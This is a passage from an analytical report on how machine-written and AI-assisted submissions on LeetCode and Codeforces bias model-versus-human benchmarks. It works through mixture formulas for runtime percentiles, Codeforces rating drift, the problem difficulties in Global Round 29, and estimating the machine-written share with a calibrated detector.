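The choice of models can matter more. It would have made little difference in 2023, when *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* found almost no gap in speed between models. Rua and colleagues found larger gaps among the 13 models they compared in late 2026. They paired the models' correct programs for each problem and language, counted the faster one as the winner, and treated near-equal times as half a win each. Across seven languages, the average chance of beating another model ranged from 39% for Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 62% for GPT-6 Astra. In Python it ranged from 30% for Grok 4.6 to 63% for Claude Opus 5.5. If M were in that Python range, the example's H would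 be between 63% and 77%, a much narrower range than 47% to 90%.

Those averages give every rival equal weight, but users don't choose models equally often. Rua and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and calculates its chance of winning as that strength divided by the sum of both competitors' strengths. The published averages imply that GPT-6 Astra would beat Claude Opus 5.5 about 54% of the time and Grok 4.6 about 70% of the time. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had a percentile of 63 in a pool that was 30% machine-written. H would be about 67% if Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the machine entries and about 60% if Grok 4.6 did, so the published figure would be too low in the first case and too high in the second.

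Researchers rarely know which models a platform's users preferred, but they can calculate M separately for each likely model and report the lowest and highest resulting H. Any mixture of those models has an M between the extremes, so the true H will lie in that range as long as the list includes the models people actually used.

M also has to be for the same programming language as the comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a 54% chance of beating another model in C++ but only 41% in Python. The PerfArena figures are a rough guide at best for other LeetCode problems, because PerfArena chose the problems where users' running times differed most. It also took only one program per model for each problem and language, so the results don't show how much the speed of a model's programs varies between attempts.

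### Tied running times

On many easy problems, a large share of accepted programs have the same reported running time. LeetCode also groups times into intervals, which Rua and colleagues call buckets. They rejected problems with fewer than 15 buckets because the percentiles were too coarse and unstable.

The mixture formula works with any rule for ties, as long as P, H and M all use the same one. LeetCode's percentile counts only slower submissions, so a tie is not a win. Suppose the tested model beats 35% of the machine-written entries, ties with 30% and loses to 35%. M is then 35% by LeetCode's rule but 50% if a tie counts as half a win, as it does in PerfArena. Using 50% with a LeetCode percentile of 63 would give an H of 69% instead of the correct 75%.

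### Repeat submissions

LeetCode's percentile is calculated over submissions, not people, so π must be the share of submissions that are machine-written. Suppose 10% of users submit machine-written programs and the rest write their own. If each user in the first group submits one program and everyone else submits three accepted versions, π is below 4%. If those in the first group submit three versions each and everyone else submits one, π is 25%.

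Repeat submissions are common on contest platforms, and many are failed attempts. The Codeforces data of Pan and colleagues contain about 13 submissions for each time someone took part in a contest. Only accepted programs count towards a runtime percentile, but people who keep improving a solution can still account for much of a pool. H then gives those people extra weight, so a study comparing a model with programmers would need to keep one entry per person, which isn't possible with LeetCode's published distributions.

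### AI-assisted entries

The formula has only two classes, and AI-assisted entries belong to neither. There may be many of these entries, since 43% of contestants in the survey by Pan and colleagues said they used language models at least occasionally in training.

A third term solves the algebra. If assisted entries make up a fraction α of the pool and the model beats a fraction A of them, then:

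P = (1 − π − α)H + αA + πM

Suppose 30% of the pool is machine-written and another 20% is AI-assisted, and the model being tested beats 63% of all entries and 40% of the machine-written ones. If it beats assisted entries as often as human ones, it beats 73% of the human entries. If it beats assisted entries only as often as machine-written ones, it beats 86% of the human entries. A researcher who doesn't know how fast assisted code is can report both figures, but they aren't strict limits. A person who uses AI to tune a program may produce faster code than either would alone, in which case the tested model would beat fewer than 40% of the assisted entries and more than 86% of the human ones.

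### A machine share that varies

Machine-written entries are unlikely to be spread evenly. Pan and colleagues found that Codeforces organisers removed 2–3% of participants for rule violations in the two easiest divisions but only 0.18% in the hardest. The share of accepted programs written in Python also rose after September 2024, which could reflect greater use of AI but doesn't prove it. The share of machine-written entries in LeetCode pools may similarly vary with the problem's difficulty and age and the programming language's popularity.

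Putting an average π into the formula can therefore give the wrong answer. For example, on an easy problem with a machine share of 50%, the model might beat 80% of human entries and 40% of machine-written ones. On a hard problem with a machine share of 10%, it might beat half of each. Its percentiles would be 60 and 50, and the true average of H would be 65%. But putting the averages of P, π and M (55%, 30% and 45%) into the formula gives an H of 59%. The error arises because the machine share is larger on the problem where the model's success rates against human and machine-written entries differ more.

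Calculating H for each problem and averaging the results avoids this error and can also narrow the bounds. Suppose a model's average of 63 comes from percentiles of 95 and 31 on two problems, each with a machine share of 30%. H can't exceed 100% on the first problem or 44% on the second, so the average is at most 72%. Calculated from the average percentile alone, the limit would be 90%. Readers therefore have a better chance of correcting for machine-written entries when a study publishes a percentile for every problem, not only a mean.

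## Reading a contest rank or rating

A contest rank depends on how many people finish ahead of the model, and an Elo-style rating also depends on how strong those people are. Accounts that submit machine-written or AI-assisted code during contests ("assisted accounts") can distort both by taking places above the model and, over time, changing the ratings of the people it is compared with.

### An early study of ranks

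In *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, Hou and Ji (2024) tested seven language models on past contests from the practice sites LeetCode and GeeksforGeeks, allowing up to five attempts per problem. GPT-4, which could run its code and see the judge's error messages, did best. It finished above the 85th percentile in 21 of 26 contests held after its training data ended, and in the top 100 in three LeetCode contests with more than 18,000 participants each. Most of the other models were around the 60th percentile.

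Hou and Ji considered this a rigorous comparison with people because the sites prohibit cheating and disqualify anyone they catch. A few undetected cheaters would not have changed the result much. If GPT-4 beat 85% of a field in which 5% of the entries were machine-written, then by the mixture formula it beat between 84% and 89% of the human entries. The strength of the field is a bigger problem. More than 40% of the human participants failed even the easiest task, so a high percentile in these contests may not require much skill. Unlike a percentile, a rating takes the strength of the opponents into account.

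### How Codeforces rates contestants

A Codeforces rating predicts who will finish ahead of whom. If two contestants have ratings Ri and Rj, the probability that the first beats the second is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of beating the other. A 200-point lead raises the higher-rated contestant's chance to 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. Only the difference matters, so the chances are the same for 1700 against 1500 as for 2700 against 2500.

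Mirzayanov explained how Codeforces updates ratings in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015). The site calculates each contestant's expected place by adding up the probabilities that each of the others will finish ahead, then adding one because places start at 1. Before one round in 2015, the contestant "tourist" had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7, while "Petr", with a rating of 3029, had an expected place of about 10.7.

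After the contest, the site takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places and finds the rating at which that result would have been the expected place. The contestant's rating then moves halfway towards that figure. If 1,001 people enter a contest, all rated 1500, everyone's expected place is 501. A contestant who finishes 101st has a geometric mean of about 225, which corresponds to a rating of about 1716. Half the difference is 108 points, so the new rating is 1608, before a small correction for inflation.

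### From a model's rank to a rating

A newly tested model has no old rating to adjust, so researchers look for the rating at which its expected rank would equal the rank it achieved. In *CodeElo*, Quan and colleagues find the rating r that solves:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri)/400))

Here m is the model's rank, and the sum is over the human contestants, whose ratings are ri. The sum decreases as r increases, so a computer can find r by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values.

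For example, suppose a model competes against 1,000 people rated 1500, and 100 of them finish ahead of it. A 10% chance of losing to each person corresponds to a rating of about 1882. The *CodeElo* equation uses the model's rank, 101, instead of the number of people ahead, which lowers the rating by 2 points. Using the rank also gives a contest winner a finite rating, which would be infinite if the equation used the number of people ahead, since that number is zero.

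Quan and colleagues applied this method to 54 contests and averaged each model's results. Codeforces judged the models' programs with the same hidden tests it used for the contestants. The models received no time penalty, although human contestants score less on a problem the longer they take to solve it.

o1-mini's 1578 was the highest rating, well ahead of the 1261 for QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. The other models were all in the lowest quarter of human participants. To convert ratings to percentiles, the team used the public ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024, which put 1571 at the 89th percentile and 1254 at the 63rd.

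These percentiles are less reliable than the ratings because many of the lowest-rated users are probably newcomers rather than poor programmers. In the table, 14% of users had ratings of 437 or lower. Codeforces starts new accounts at a low displayed rating and adds bonus points over their first six contests. Two people who commented on Mirzayanov's original post about ratings had 423 and 443 after a single contest. A model's percentile among established contestants would therefore be lower.

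Later studies mostly vary the same method. *Nemotron-Cascade* uses the ratings contestants held before each round and averages the model's results over 51 rounds. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a similar approach with 40 rounds from the two harder divisions. *Solvita* (2026), which tests a coding agent, inserts it into the official standings and leaves out only contestants who are unrated or whose ratings are missing, so assisted accounts with a rating stay in. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* chooses the rating that makes the model's ranks most likely, given the human contestants' ratings. The team confirmed that the method recovers people's known ratings.

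### What assisted entries do at once

Now suppose that 50 more of the 1,000 people use AI and finish above the model, while their ratings are still 1500. The model's programs are the same, but 150 people are now ahead of it instead of 100, so its rating falls from 1882 to about 1801.

The same 50 entries lower a stronger model's rating much more. If only 10 people would have finished ahead of the model without them, its rating falls from about 2298 to 1978. If 500 people would have finished ahead, it falls from 1500 to 1465. Near the top of a field like this, each doubling of the number of people ahead lowers the rating by about 120 points. The removals that ink65536 described after the last round of 2025 reduced that user's rank number by about 4%, which by this rule would raise a rating by only around 7 points.

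Other choices in these studies can move a rating further. Zheng and colleagues tested five models on Codeforces problems from 2025. When a model produced both correct and incorrect solutions to a problem, submitting the incorrect ones first lowered its contest rating by up to 394 points. Repeating the whole test changed one model's average rating by 349 points. DeepSeek-R1's developers first reported a rating of 2029 and later reported 1530 for the same version.

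The choice of division made the largest difference. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, the easiest. Assisted entries can't explain most of that gap, because in a field rated around 1000 they would have to make up more than half of the entrants to lower a model's rating that much. Easy problems give a strong contestant few chances to pull ahead, so mistakes and penalties count for more.

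Averaging over many contests reduces the random part of these errors. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 14-billion-parameter model performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing, so an average over 51 rounds is much more informative than either result. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of assisted entries, because each one that overtakes the model lowers its rating. If this causes an 80-point error in every contest, the average over 51 contests will also be off by 80 points.

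Some errors make models look better. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tests models on AtCoder's optimisation contests, where o4-mini-high's rating would place it in the top 11.8% of people. *ALE-Bench* argues that this overstates the model's ability, because AtCoder's formula rewards high scores without penalising low ones, and recommends looking at average performance as well. A Codeforces study can also overrate a model if someone gained a high rating with AI and then does badly in a contest without it, because the model appears to have beaten a stronger person than it did.

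### How the ratings drift

The 50 assisted accounts will rise above 1500 if they keep finishing near the top. As their ratings rise, losing to them becomes the expected result for the model and no longer lowers its rating much. But Codeforces keeps the total number of rating points roughly constant, so other people lose about as many points as these accounts gain.

In the example, suppose the assisted accounts each gain 900 points and reach 2400. If the total is fixed, the other 950 contestants lose an average of 47 points and end up at about 1453. Their skill hasn't changed, so a rating of 1453 now represents the skill that 1500 used to. A model that finishes behind the same people as before gets a rating of about 1821.

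Deleting the assisted accounts from the standings helps much less after the drift. Deleting them in the first contest, when everyone was still rated 1500, would have raised the model's rating from 1801 to 1872. Deleting them later raises it only from 1821 to 1824, because most of the remaining error is in the ratings of people who never used AI.

Strong unaided contestants lose points faster than average ones. In the original field, someone rated 1882 would expect to finish 101st. If 50 assisted accounts also finish ahead, that person comes 151st and loses about 20 points in one contest, before the inflation correction. About half of the 50 would have beaten a contestant rated 1500 without assistance, so that contestant drops only about 25 places and loses about 4 points.

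Bans can make the drift worse. If an account joins at 1500, climbs to 2400 and is then banned, the 900 points it won from others leave the rating pool. Codeforces can prevent this by removing the account's results and recalculating the affected rounds, but only for results it identifies as cheating. The owner can also open a new account and start again.

It is unclear how many assisted accounts climb this far. DNR, a Codeforces user, posted that AI had solved seven problems in a Division 1 round, enough for a fast cheater to place fourth or better. Assisted accounts had also finished ahead of tourist in the division's two latest rounds. Someone replying to the post described a common pattern in which an account finishes between 500th and 5,000th in a few easier contests, then reaches the top 50 in Division 1. DNR concluded that ratings no longer had much value. But Codeforces was still removing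 entries when the post appeared, so some of those results may not have lasted.

Yao found evidence that AI use doesn't always raise ratings. The study followed Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for a practice pattern consistent with AI use: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. Among users without a record in major in-person contests, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release gained fewer rating points. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Yao notes that time limits and penalties tend to hurt contestants who rely on AI without the underlying skill.

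This doesn't rule out drift. Yao measured how people practised, not whether they used AI in rated contests, and a person can practise with AI but compete without it. Much of the study period also came before reasoning models could solve hard problems. The result suggests that a few accounts that cheat effectively may cause most of the drift, while many other AI users gain little or even lose points.

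### What the inflation correction can offset

Codeforces corrects ratings after every contest, but the correction addresses a different problem, which is that the basic update tends to add more points than it removes. This happens because the geometric mean is closer to the better of the two places. According to Mirzayanov, Codeforces first subtracts the average change plus one point from everyone's rating, so the total falls slightly. A commenter on the 2010 post calculated that one Division 1 round in 2019 removed 969 points in all.

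This correction keeps the average rating stable, but it doesn't protect unaided contestants. If assisted accounts gain a lot of points, the average change goes up, and the correction subtracts more from everyone. Part of the assisted accounts' gain therefore comes from people they didn't overtake.

A further adjustment depends on the average rating change among a group of the contestants rated highest before the round. If the group gained points on average, everyone loses that average, up to about 10 points. If the group lost points, no adjustment is made, so the best unaided contestants don't get back any points when assisted accounts push them down. The adjustment can prevent ratings at the top from growing without limit, but it can't restore the skill that a given rating used to represent.

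Even a perfect correction could not detect a change that affected everyone equally. If AI help improved every contestant by the equivalent of 200 points, they would finish in the same order as before and their ratings would not change. An unchanged model would lose to more of them and get a rating 200 points lower. The ratings alone can't show whether the pool got better or the model got worse. Detecting the shift would require an outside reference, such as contestants' results in supervised contests.

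### Difficulty ratings and Global Round 29

Some studies rate a model by the difficulty of the problems it solves, not by its contest standing. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty after the contest, on the same scale as people's ratings. A contestant whose rating equals the difficulty should have a 50% chance of solving the problem. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) treats each model as a contestant and finds the rating that best fits its successes and failures, given an assumption about the likely range of ratings.

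Assisted accounts affect this method too, because each problem's difficulty depends on who solved it. In a simplified example, 10 of 1,000 people rated 1500 solve a problem, and this 1% success rate implies a difficulty of about 2298. If another 20 of them solve it with AI, the success rate rises to 3% and the apparent difficulty falls to about 2104, even though the problem is just as hard for someone working without AI.

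Something like this happened in Codeforces Global Round 29 on 20 September 2025. BernatP (2025), one of the problem setters, announced that problem F was worth 3000 points and G 4500, so the setters expected G to be much harder. But according to Um_nik, who coordinated the round, more contestants solved G than F. Before any removals, one participant counted 204 people who had solved G. The setters said there had been a lot of cheating on G.

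G was a number theory problem about towers of exponents, and AI seems to have handled it well. After the contest, one participant posted a chat in which GPT-5 Pro produced a program that passed the sample tests and matched accepted submissions on some other tests. Many of the accounts that solved G had low ratings and had failed easier problems. SirOcylder, another participant, complained that these accounts had pushed down regular Division 1 contestants who had worked through the problem themselves.

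The cheating also affected which problems honest contestants tried. Codeforces shows how many people have solved each problem during a round, and contestants use the counts to decide what to try next. Um_nik says many skipped F, and sometimes even E, because G looked easy. One contestant reported falling from 30th to 200th after spending the rest of the contest on G. Another abandoned a slow solution to F and moved to E because so few people had solved F.

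In the raw results, assisted solutions therefore made G look easier than it was, and honest contestants who skipped F made F look harder. Um_nik suggests that a high solve count may now measure a problem's difficulty for language models more than its difficulty for people.

The effect on a model's rating depends on the whole set of problems. If a model tries every problem once, and the probability of solving each one follows the Elo formula, the best-fitting rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number, regardless of which ones the model solved. For a model that solves one of two problems, the rating is the average of their difficulties, so difficulties of 3100 and 2800 give a rating of 2950. If cheating lowers the first difficulty to 2700, the rating drops to 2750. If skipping also raises the second to 2900, the rating rises to 2800.

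One mislabelled problem hardly matters in a benchmark of hundreds, but the errors can add up if contestants keep using AI on the problems it solves best. If a tenth of the problems near a model's level have difficulties 200 points too low, its rating will be about 20 points too low. A study that compares success on "easy" and "hard" problems could be even less accurate, because problems hard for people but easy for models would be labelled easy.

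Removing the cheats corrected much of the distortion in Global Round 29. Codeforces now lists G at 3100 and F at 2800, which restores the intended order. SirOcylder later reported that the site had also rolled back the ratings. But some honest contestants skipped F, and removing cheats can't add the solutions they would have found, so 2800 may still be too high. G's difficulty may be too high as well, because any honest solutions that Codeforces removed by mistake would make G look harder. Um_nik thought some of the methods for finding cheats were questionable and that there might have been several false positives.

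These repairs take time. In *When will the ratings of problems and cheaters be calculated?* (2026), the user jerrywang0916 complained in April that new problems had gone a month without difficulty ratings, and that contestants' ratings from several rounds had not been recalculated after 20 days. A researcher who downloads the data soon after a round may therefore get uncorrected ratings, even if Codeforces later fixes them.

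### Which results would change with older ratings

Using contestants' ratings from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would change results most for strong models in recent contests. Few people finish ahead of such models, so each AI-assisted entry matters more, and the contestants' ratings have had longer to drift. The 2025 rounds in *Nemotron-Cascade* and its successor are the most sensitive to this change, especially those in which the models placed near the top. o1-mini's rating of 1578 in *CodeElo* is less sensitive, because most of those contests took place before reasoning models were available. The ratings of weak models in *CodeElo* would hardly change, and AlphaCode's contests were all in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

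Among the studies based on problem difficulty, *LiveCodeBench Pro* is more exposed to machine-written submissions than *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), which takes its problems from CodeContests, a 2021 collection.

Using old ratings in the equation for a new contest would cause other errors, though. Newer contestants have no rating from 2022, and the others have changed since then. In one of Yao's analyses, the ratings of 6,690 active users averaged about 300 points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. If a contest's entrants had all improved that much, using their old ratings would lower the model's rating by 300 points, far more than the 80 points in the worked example. The assisted entries would also still be in the standings. Using old contests with their old ratings avoids both problems but increases the risk of test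 leakage.

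## Estimating how much of the pool is machine-written

No published study seems to estimate the machine share, π, for LeetCode, Codeforces or AtCoder. Researchers who need a figure have to infer it from official removals, contest behaviour, surveys, practice records and the code itself. Most of this evidence suggests that AI use has grown but doesn't show how common it is. The most promising way to get a number is to run a large sample of the pool through a detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a piece of code, and then correct for the detector's errors.

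### Official removals

Codeforces marks invalidated submissions as "skipped". Across the 4.84 million participations in their Codeforces data, Pan and colleagues counted everyone who had a skipped submission and whom the site had removed from the standings. The removal rate was 2–3% in the two easiest divisions, about 1.8% in Division 2, and 0.18% in Division 1. The removal rates did not jump after Codeforces restricted AI in September 2024, and in Divisions 2 and 3 they fell slightly.

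These rates depend on how many cheaters the site catches, so they are not estimates of π. Suppose 80% of the removals in Division 2 were for using AI. If Codeforces caught half of the AI users, 2.9% of contestants used AI. If it caught one in ten, 14% did. A flat removal rate doesn't mean AI use stayed flat either, since use could have doubled while the chance of getting caught halved.

Interviews in the same study suggest that platforms miss many AI-written submissions. One contestant who helps run beginner contests had seen people rely on AI in thirty contests without a single automatic flag. A moderator of Luogu, a large Chinese platform, said the team could catch 200 AI cheaters in an evening, but they would return with new accounts. Another Luogu moderator, PinkieRabbit, wrote in *AI language models and cheating in online contests* (August 2023) that every sufficiently easy contest was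 already drawing AI-generated submissions to its easy problems.

Organisers may also check some contestants more closely than others. A Codeforces user, chenhongrui, reported that seven of the top ten in one Division 2 round had been found using AI, and argued that the site caught them only because they ranked high. If so, 70% is far too high an estimate of AI use in the whole round, and the round's removal rate is too low an estimate. The low rate in Division 1 could mean that strong contestants cheat less or that they hide it better.

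ink65536 made the mistake of treating removals as prevalence. The user divided the 124 removals after the last round of 2025 by 3,000 and concluded that 4.13% of top contestants had relied on AI. The same post says there must be more cheaters whom the site has not detected, in which case the removals can't measure how many there are.

### Python and regular timing

Pan and colleagues also looked for signs of AI use that don't depend on enforcement. Python's share rose across the divisions after September 2024, with large relative gains in the middle and upper ones. Chatbots often answer in Python unless the user asks for another language, so machine-written submissions could have caused the rise, but so could an influx of people who learned Python at school. A large relative gain may also be a small part of the pool. For example, a rise from 2% to 4% of accepted programs would double Python's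 share but add only two percentage points. Machine-written C++, the main language on Codeforces, would not add to Python's share at all.

The team's other sign was regular timing, since someone who pastes in one answer after another might submit at nearly equal intervals. For each contestant with at least three accepted submissions, it calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between them. It called the timing highly uniform if the coefficient was below 0.2, and extremely uniform if below 0.05. Highly uniform cases increased sharply in Division 2, Division 4 and the educational rounds, and there were tens of thousands of extremely uniform cases.

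Chance could produce many of these cases. A contestant with three accepted submissions has only two gaps, and gaps of 20 and 26 minutes are similar enough to count as highly uniform. If the three submissions came at random moments, 14% to 20% of these contestants would meet the 0.2 threshold, and 3.5% to 5% would meet the 0.05 threshold for extreme cases, depending on which formula for the standard deviation the team used. The reported growth is in the number of cases, which also rises when more people take part. It would be more informative to compare the share of uniform cases among people who solved the same number of problems. A script could still produce regular timing without a language model, and Pan and colleagues don't treat either sign as proof of cheating.

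### What contestants say

In the team's survey of 207 contestants, 43% said they used language models at least occasionally in training, and 25% said they did so often. Neither figure is a usable estimate of π, because the team didn't ask how many of a person's accepted programs a model had written, and someone who asks a chatbot to explain an algorithm counts as a user even if they write all their own code.

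For contests, the survey is even less useful. About 89% of respondents agreed that using AI in an official contest is cheating, so few are likely to admit doing it, and Pan and colleagues expect their data to understate misconduct. A volunteer-run detection system later flagged one interviewee who had condemned AI cheating. The interviewee admitted borrowing ideas from classmates during the contest but denied using a language model. Depending on whether the denial is true, the case shows either that an AI flag can catch ordinary collusion or that self-reports can be unreliable.

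The sample is also self-selected, since the team recruited through Codeforces, Luogu, Reddit and X. A better survey for estimating π would draw accounts at random, ask each person how they wrote their last five accepted programs, and weight the answers by how much each account submits. People might still lie, but they would have less reason to, because practicing with AI doesn't break any Codeforces rule.

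### Practice records

Yao searches the practice records of 10,419 Codeforces users for a pattern consistent with AI use, rather than relying on self-reports. The pattern is more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts, and fewer retries within 30 minutes of a failure. Yao compares three cohorts, grouped by when users entered their first rated contest. The last cohort starts on the day GitHub Copilot's preview began. The table gives average practice figures before and after ChatGPT's release.

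| First rated contest | Solved on first attempt | Median attempts | Quick retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 42.9% → 45.0% | 1.85 → 1.95 | 26.4% → 22.8% |
| 2019–June 2021 | 44.9% → 46.1% | 1.73 → 1.81 | 25.9% → 24.7% |
| June 2021–2024 | 41.4% → 45.6% | 1.87 → 1.74 | 26.4% → 27.2% |

Yao then adjusts for differences between users, changes common to all users and how much each user submitted. After these adjustments, first-attempt success rose 5.9 percentage points more in the newest cohort than in the oldest, and the median number of attempts fell by 0.33 more. Quick retries fell by 1.9 points more, but this result depends on the adjustment for the number of submissions. Without it, quick retries rose by 1.8 points relative to the oldest cohort.

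If machine-written code caused the whole 5.9-point difference, and people working alone solve 41% of problems on the first attempt, the share of machine-written submissions depends on how often that code succeeds first time. At a 90% success rate, users in the newest cohort would have submitted it for about 12% of the problems they tried. At 60%, they would have submitted it for about 31%. The records therefore leave a wide range, even when the whole difference is attributed to machine-written code.

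Yao's own checks make that assumption doubtful. The cohorts' practice habits were already diverging when ChatGPT came out, and they didn't change suddenly at that point. Users who joined between 2019 and June 2021, before either tool existed, had almost the same first-attempt success as those who joined later, when compared at the same stage of their careers. The gap between the newest and oldest cohorts was also close to zero on the easiest problems, where AI should help most reliably, but reached 3.9 points on problems rated 2000 to 2399. Yao concludes that a gradual change in how people practise, together with newcomers maturing into competitors, could fit the data as well as AI does.

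The same pattern can also come from very different uses of AI. Yao linked 2,480 of the users to the rosters of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose finals normally take place in person and without AI. First-attempt success shifted by 3.6 points among users on a roster and by 6.2 among the rest. But a stronger AI-like pattern was clearly linked to smaller rating gains only among users who were not on a roster.

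At the ICPC finals, contestants from the newest cohort whose practice had moved further towards the AI-like pattern tended to be on teams that solved slightly more problems. A shift of one standard deviation went with about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8. Yao's explanation is that people who let AI replace their practice rarely get through the qualifying rounds, while those who reach the finals have used AI to learn. If so, two users with identical practice statistics may have submitted very different amounts of machine-written code.

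This evidence has limits too. The ICPC result rests on 67 contestants from the newest cohort. Yao calls the difference in rating gains only suggestive, because users on a roster were more likely to be dropped from the analysis for lack of recent practice. When Yao included less active users, a stronger pattern was associated with smaller gains for users on a roster too. Yao doesn't observe AI use. The users not on a roster all had a peak rating of at least 1400, so the study leaves out most beginners, the group that reported using AI most in the survey by Pan and colleagues.

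### Style across a population

The code itself offers more direct evidence. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, looked for the influence of language models in 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers. Model-written code tends to have longer, more descriptive names, such as "max_length" where a person might write "ml", and to use more snake_case, which joins lower-case words with underscores. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025.

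To estimate the machine-written share from this 9.1-point rise, we need to know how often models use snake_case. The share would be about 18% if models used it for 90% of function names, and about 47% if they used it for 60%. Both figures assume that people's own style stayed the same. Xu and colleagues note that some of the trends began before language models became common, and suggest that people may be picking up the models' habits. They say it is impossible to work out what percentage of people use the tools.

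Style also depends on how people use a model. The team had six models solve old Codeforces problems from scratch and, separately, revise accepted human solutions. Python programs that Llama 4 Maverick wrote from scratch scored 0.23 for similarity to the human solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its revisions scored 0.85. Many people could therefore ask a model to tidy their code without changing the pool's style much.

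The GitHub figures don't apply to coding platforms. The team found fewer clear trends in C and C++ than in Python, and contest programs are short, with many one-letter names. LeetCode supplies the name of the main function, so only names inside the function could help identify machine-written code.

A platform study could use the same idea with better reference data. Liang and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to scientific writing, using shifts in word frequencies to estimate that the share of AI-modified content had reached up to 22% in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers, without classifying individual papers. For code, a researcher could measure names, comments and spacing in old human solutions and in generated solutions to the same problems, then find the mixture of the two that best matches the current pool.

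### Correcting a detector's count

A detector combines many such features into a single decision. Even one that is too inaccurate to judge individual submissions can help estimate π, as long as its error rates are known. The false positive rate, e, is the fraction of human-written submissions that it flags. Its sensitivity, s, is the fraction of machine-written submissions that it flags. The flagged share of the whole pool, f, is then:

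f = πs + (1 − π)e

Subtracting e from both sides gives f − e = π(s − e), so:

π = (f − e) / (s − e)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector flags 2,400 of 10,000 submissions. If its false positive rate is 10% and its sensitivity is 80%, the machine-written share π is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. The detector would then have flagged 1,600 of the 2,000 machine-written submissions and 800 of the 8,000 human ones. The estimate of the total would be correct even though a third of the flags were wrong.

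The result is sensitive to both error rates. The table shows π when the detector flags 24% of the pool.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 25% | 21% |
| 10% | 28% | 20% | 16% |
| 15% | 20% | 14% | 11% |

Random error is a smaller problem. With 1,000 submissions from the pool, and 500 human and 500 machine-written ones to measure the error rates, the standard error in the example would be about 2.5 percentage points.

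The more often the detector flags AI-assisted submissions, the more each one adds to the estimate. In the example, if it flagged 45% of assisted code, halfway between the two rates, each assisted submission would count as half a machine-written one. The estimate is a weighted total of machine-written and assisted submissions, and a researcher should test the detector on some assisted code to find the weight.

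The formula also gives an upper limit on π when the false positive rate is unknown. The flagged machine-written submissions are only part of all flagged submissions, so πs can't exceed f, and π can't exceed f/s. If the detector flags 24% of the pool and catches at least 60% of machine-written code, π is at most 40%. The bounds on a runtime percentile require a maximum of this kind.

### Calibration on old code

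A detector's false positive rate has to be measured on code that people certainly wrote. Submissions from before 29 June 2021, when Copilot's preview began, are the safest choice. *Whodunit* (2024), a study of problems on the contest platform CodeChef, excluded solutions submitted after AI assistants became available, to keep AI-written code out of its human sample. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained its detector on Python functions from 2018 and similar AI-generated functions. It estimated that newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced programmers for 28%.

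A researcher can calibrate a detector for a coding platform by running it on old accepted submissions and treating every flag as a false positive. The old submissions should match the current pool in programming language, problem difficulty and, as far as possible, author rating. They also must not include code used to train the detector, because the detector would probably make fewer mistakes on that code than on new code.

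Sensitivity has to be measured on machine-generated programs. These should solve the same problems as the submissions in the pool and come from the models people were using when the pool formed. Deleting comments and renaming variables can hide a program from a detector, so the test set should include edited programs. Sensitivity measured only on unedited output will be too high, which makes the estimate of π too low.

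Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, show what can happen when a detector isn't calibrated on the code under study. They ran the detector DetectCodeGPT on yearly snapshots of eight software projects from October 2021 to October 2025. It flagged 41.38% of the code in Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, in 2021 and 25.68% in 2025. For Guava, a Java library from Google, the share fell from 56.6% to 37.67%. If these figures were accurate, AI would have written much of the code just as the first tools appeared, and a smaller share as the tools improved.

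Most of the flags in 2021 must have been false positives, because the Copilot preview was only about four months old. If all of them were, Kafka's false positive rate was 41.38%. Applying that rate to 2025, with an assumed sensitivity of 80%, gives a machine-written share of −41%. A negative share of that size can't be random error, so the false positive rate must have changed as the code changed. In another project, Act, the flagged share rose from 10.64% to 22.19%, and the same calculation gives 17%. That figure is plausible, but this isn't enough reason to trust it when the same method gives an impossible result for Kafka.

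Ji and colleagues give several reasons for the early flags, including that many of the flagged files were repetitive tests. DetectCodeGPT adds random spaces and line breaks to code and measures how much this lowers the code's probability under a language model. For repetitive code, the drop is much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Contest code could cause similar errors, since many contestants paste their own template into every submission.

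The results also depend heavily on the detector's threshold. Ji and colleagues used a default value from earlier work, and lowering it by 20% made the detector flag over 90% of the code in every project. They warn that the early rates are not evidence of AI use and treat them only as a baseline. Changes over time are hard to interpret too, because newer models may write code that is harder to detect, and each snapshot includes old code still in the project, which dilutes any change in new code. DetectCodeGPT also can't process C or C++, which is a more basic problem for using it on Codeforces.

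### A drift test on old problems

Calibration on old code assumes that people still write code as they did before 2021. A drift test can check this by comparing submissions to the same problems over time, which rules out differences between problems as the cause of any change in the code. Many Codeforces problems from before 2020 still attract submissions, and the code and submission dates are public.

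The researcher runs the same detector on accepted programs in one language from several periods. At least two periods should fall before June 2021, to show how fast human style was already changing. The main comparison is with programs from after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Programs from between those dates are best kept separate, because only some programmers had access to Copilot then.

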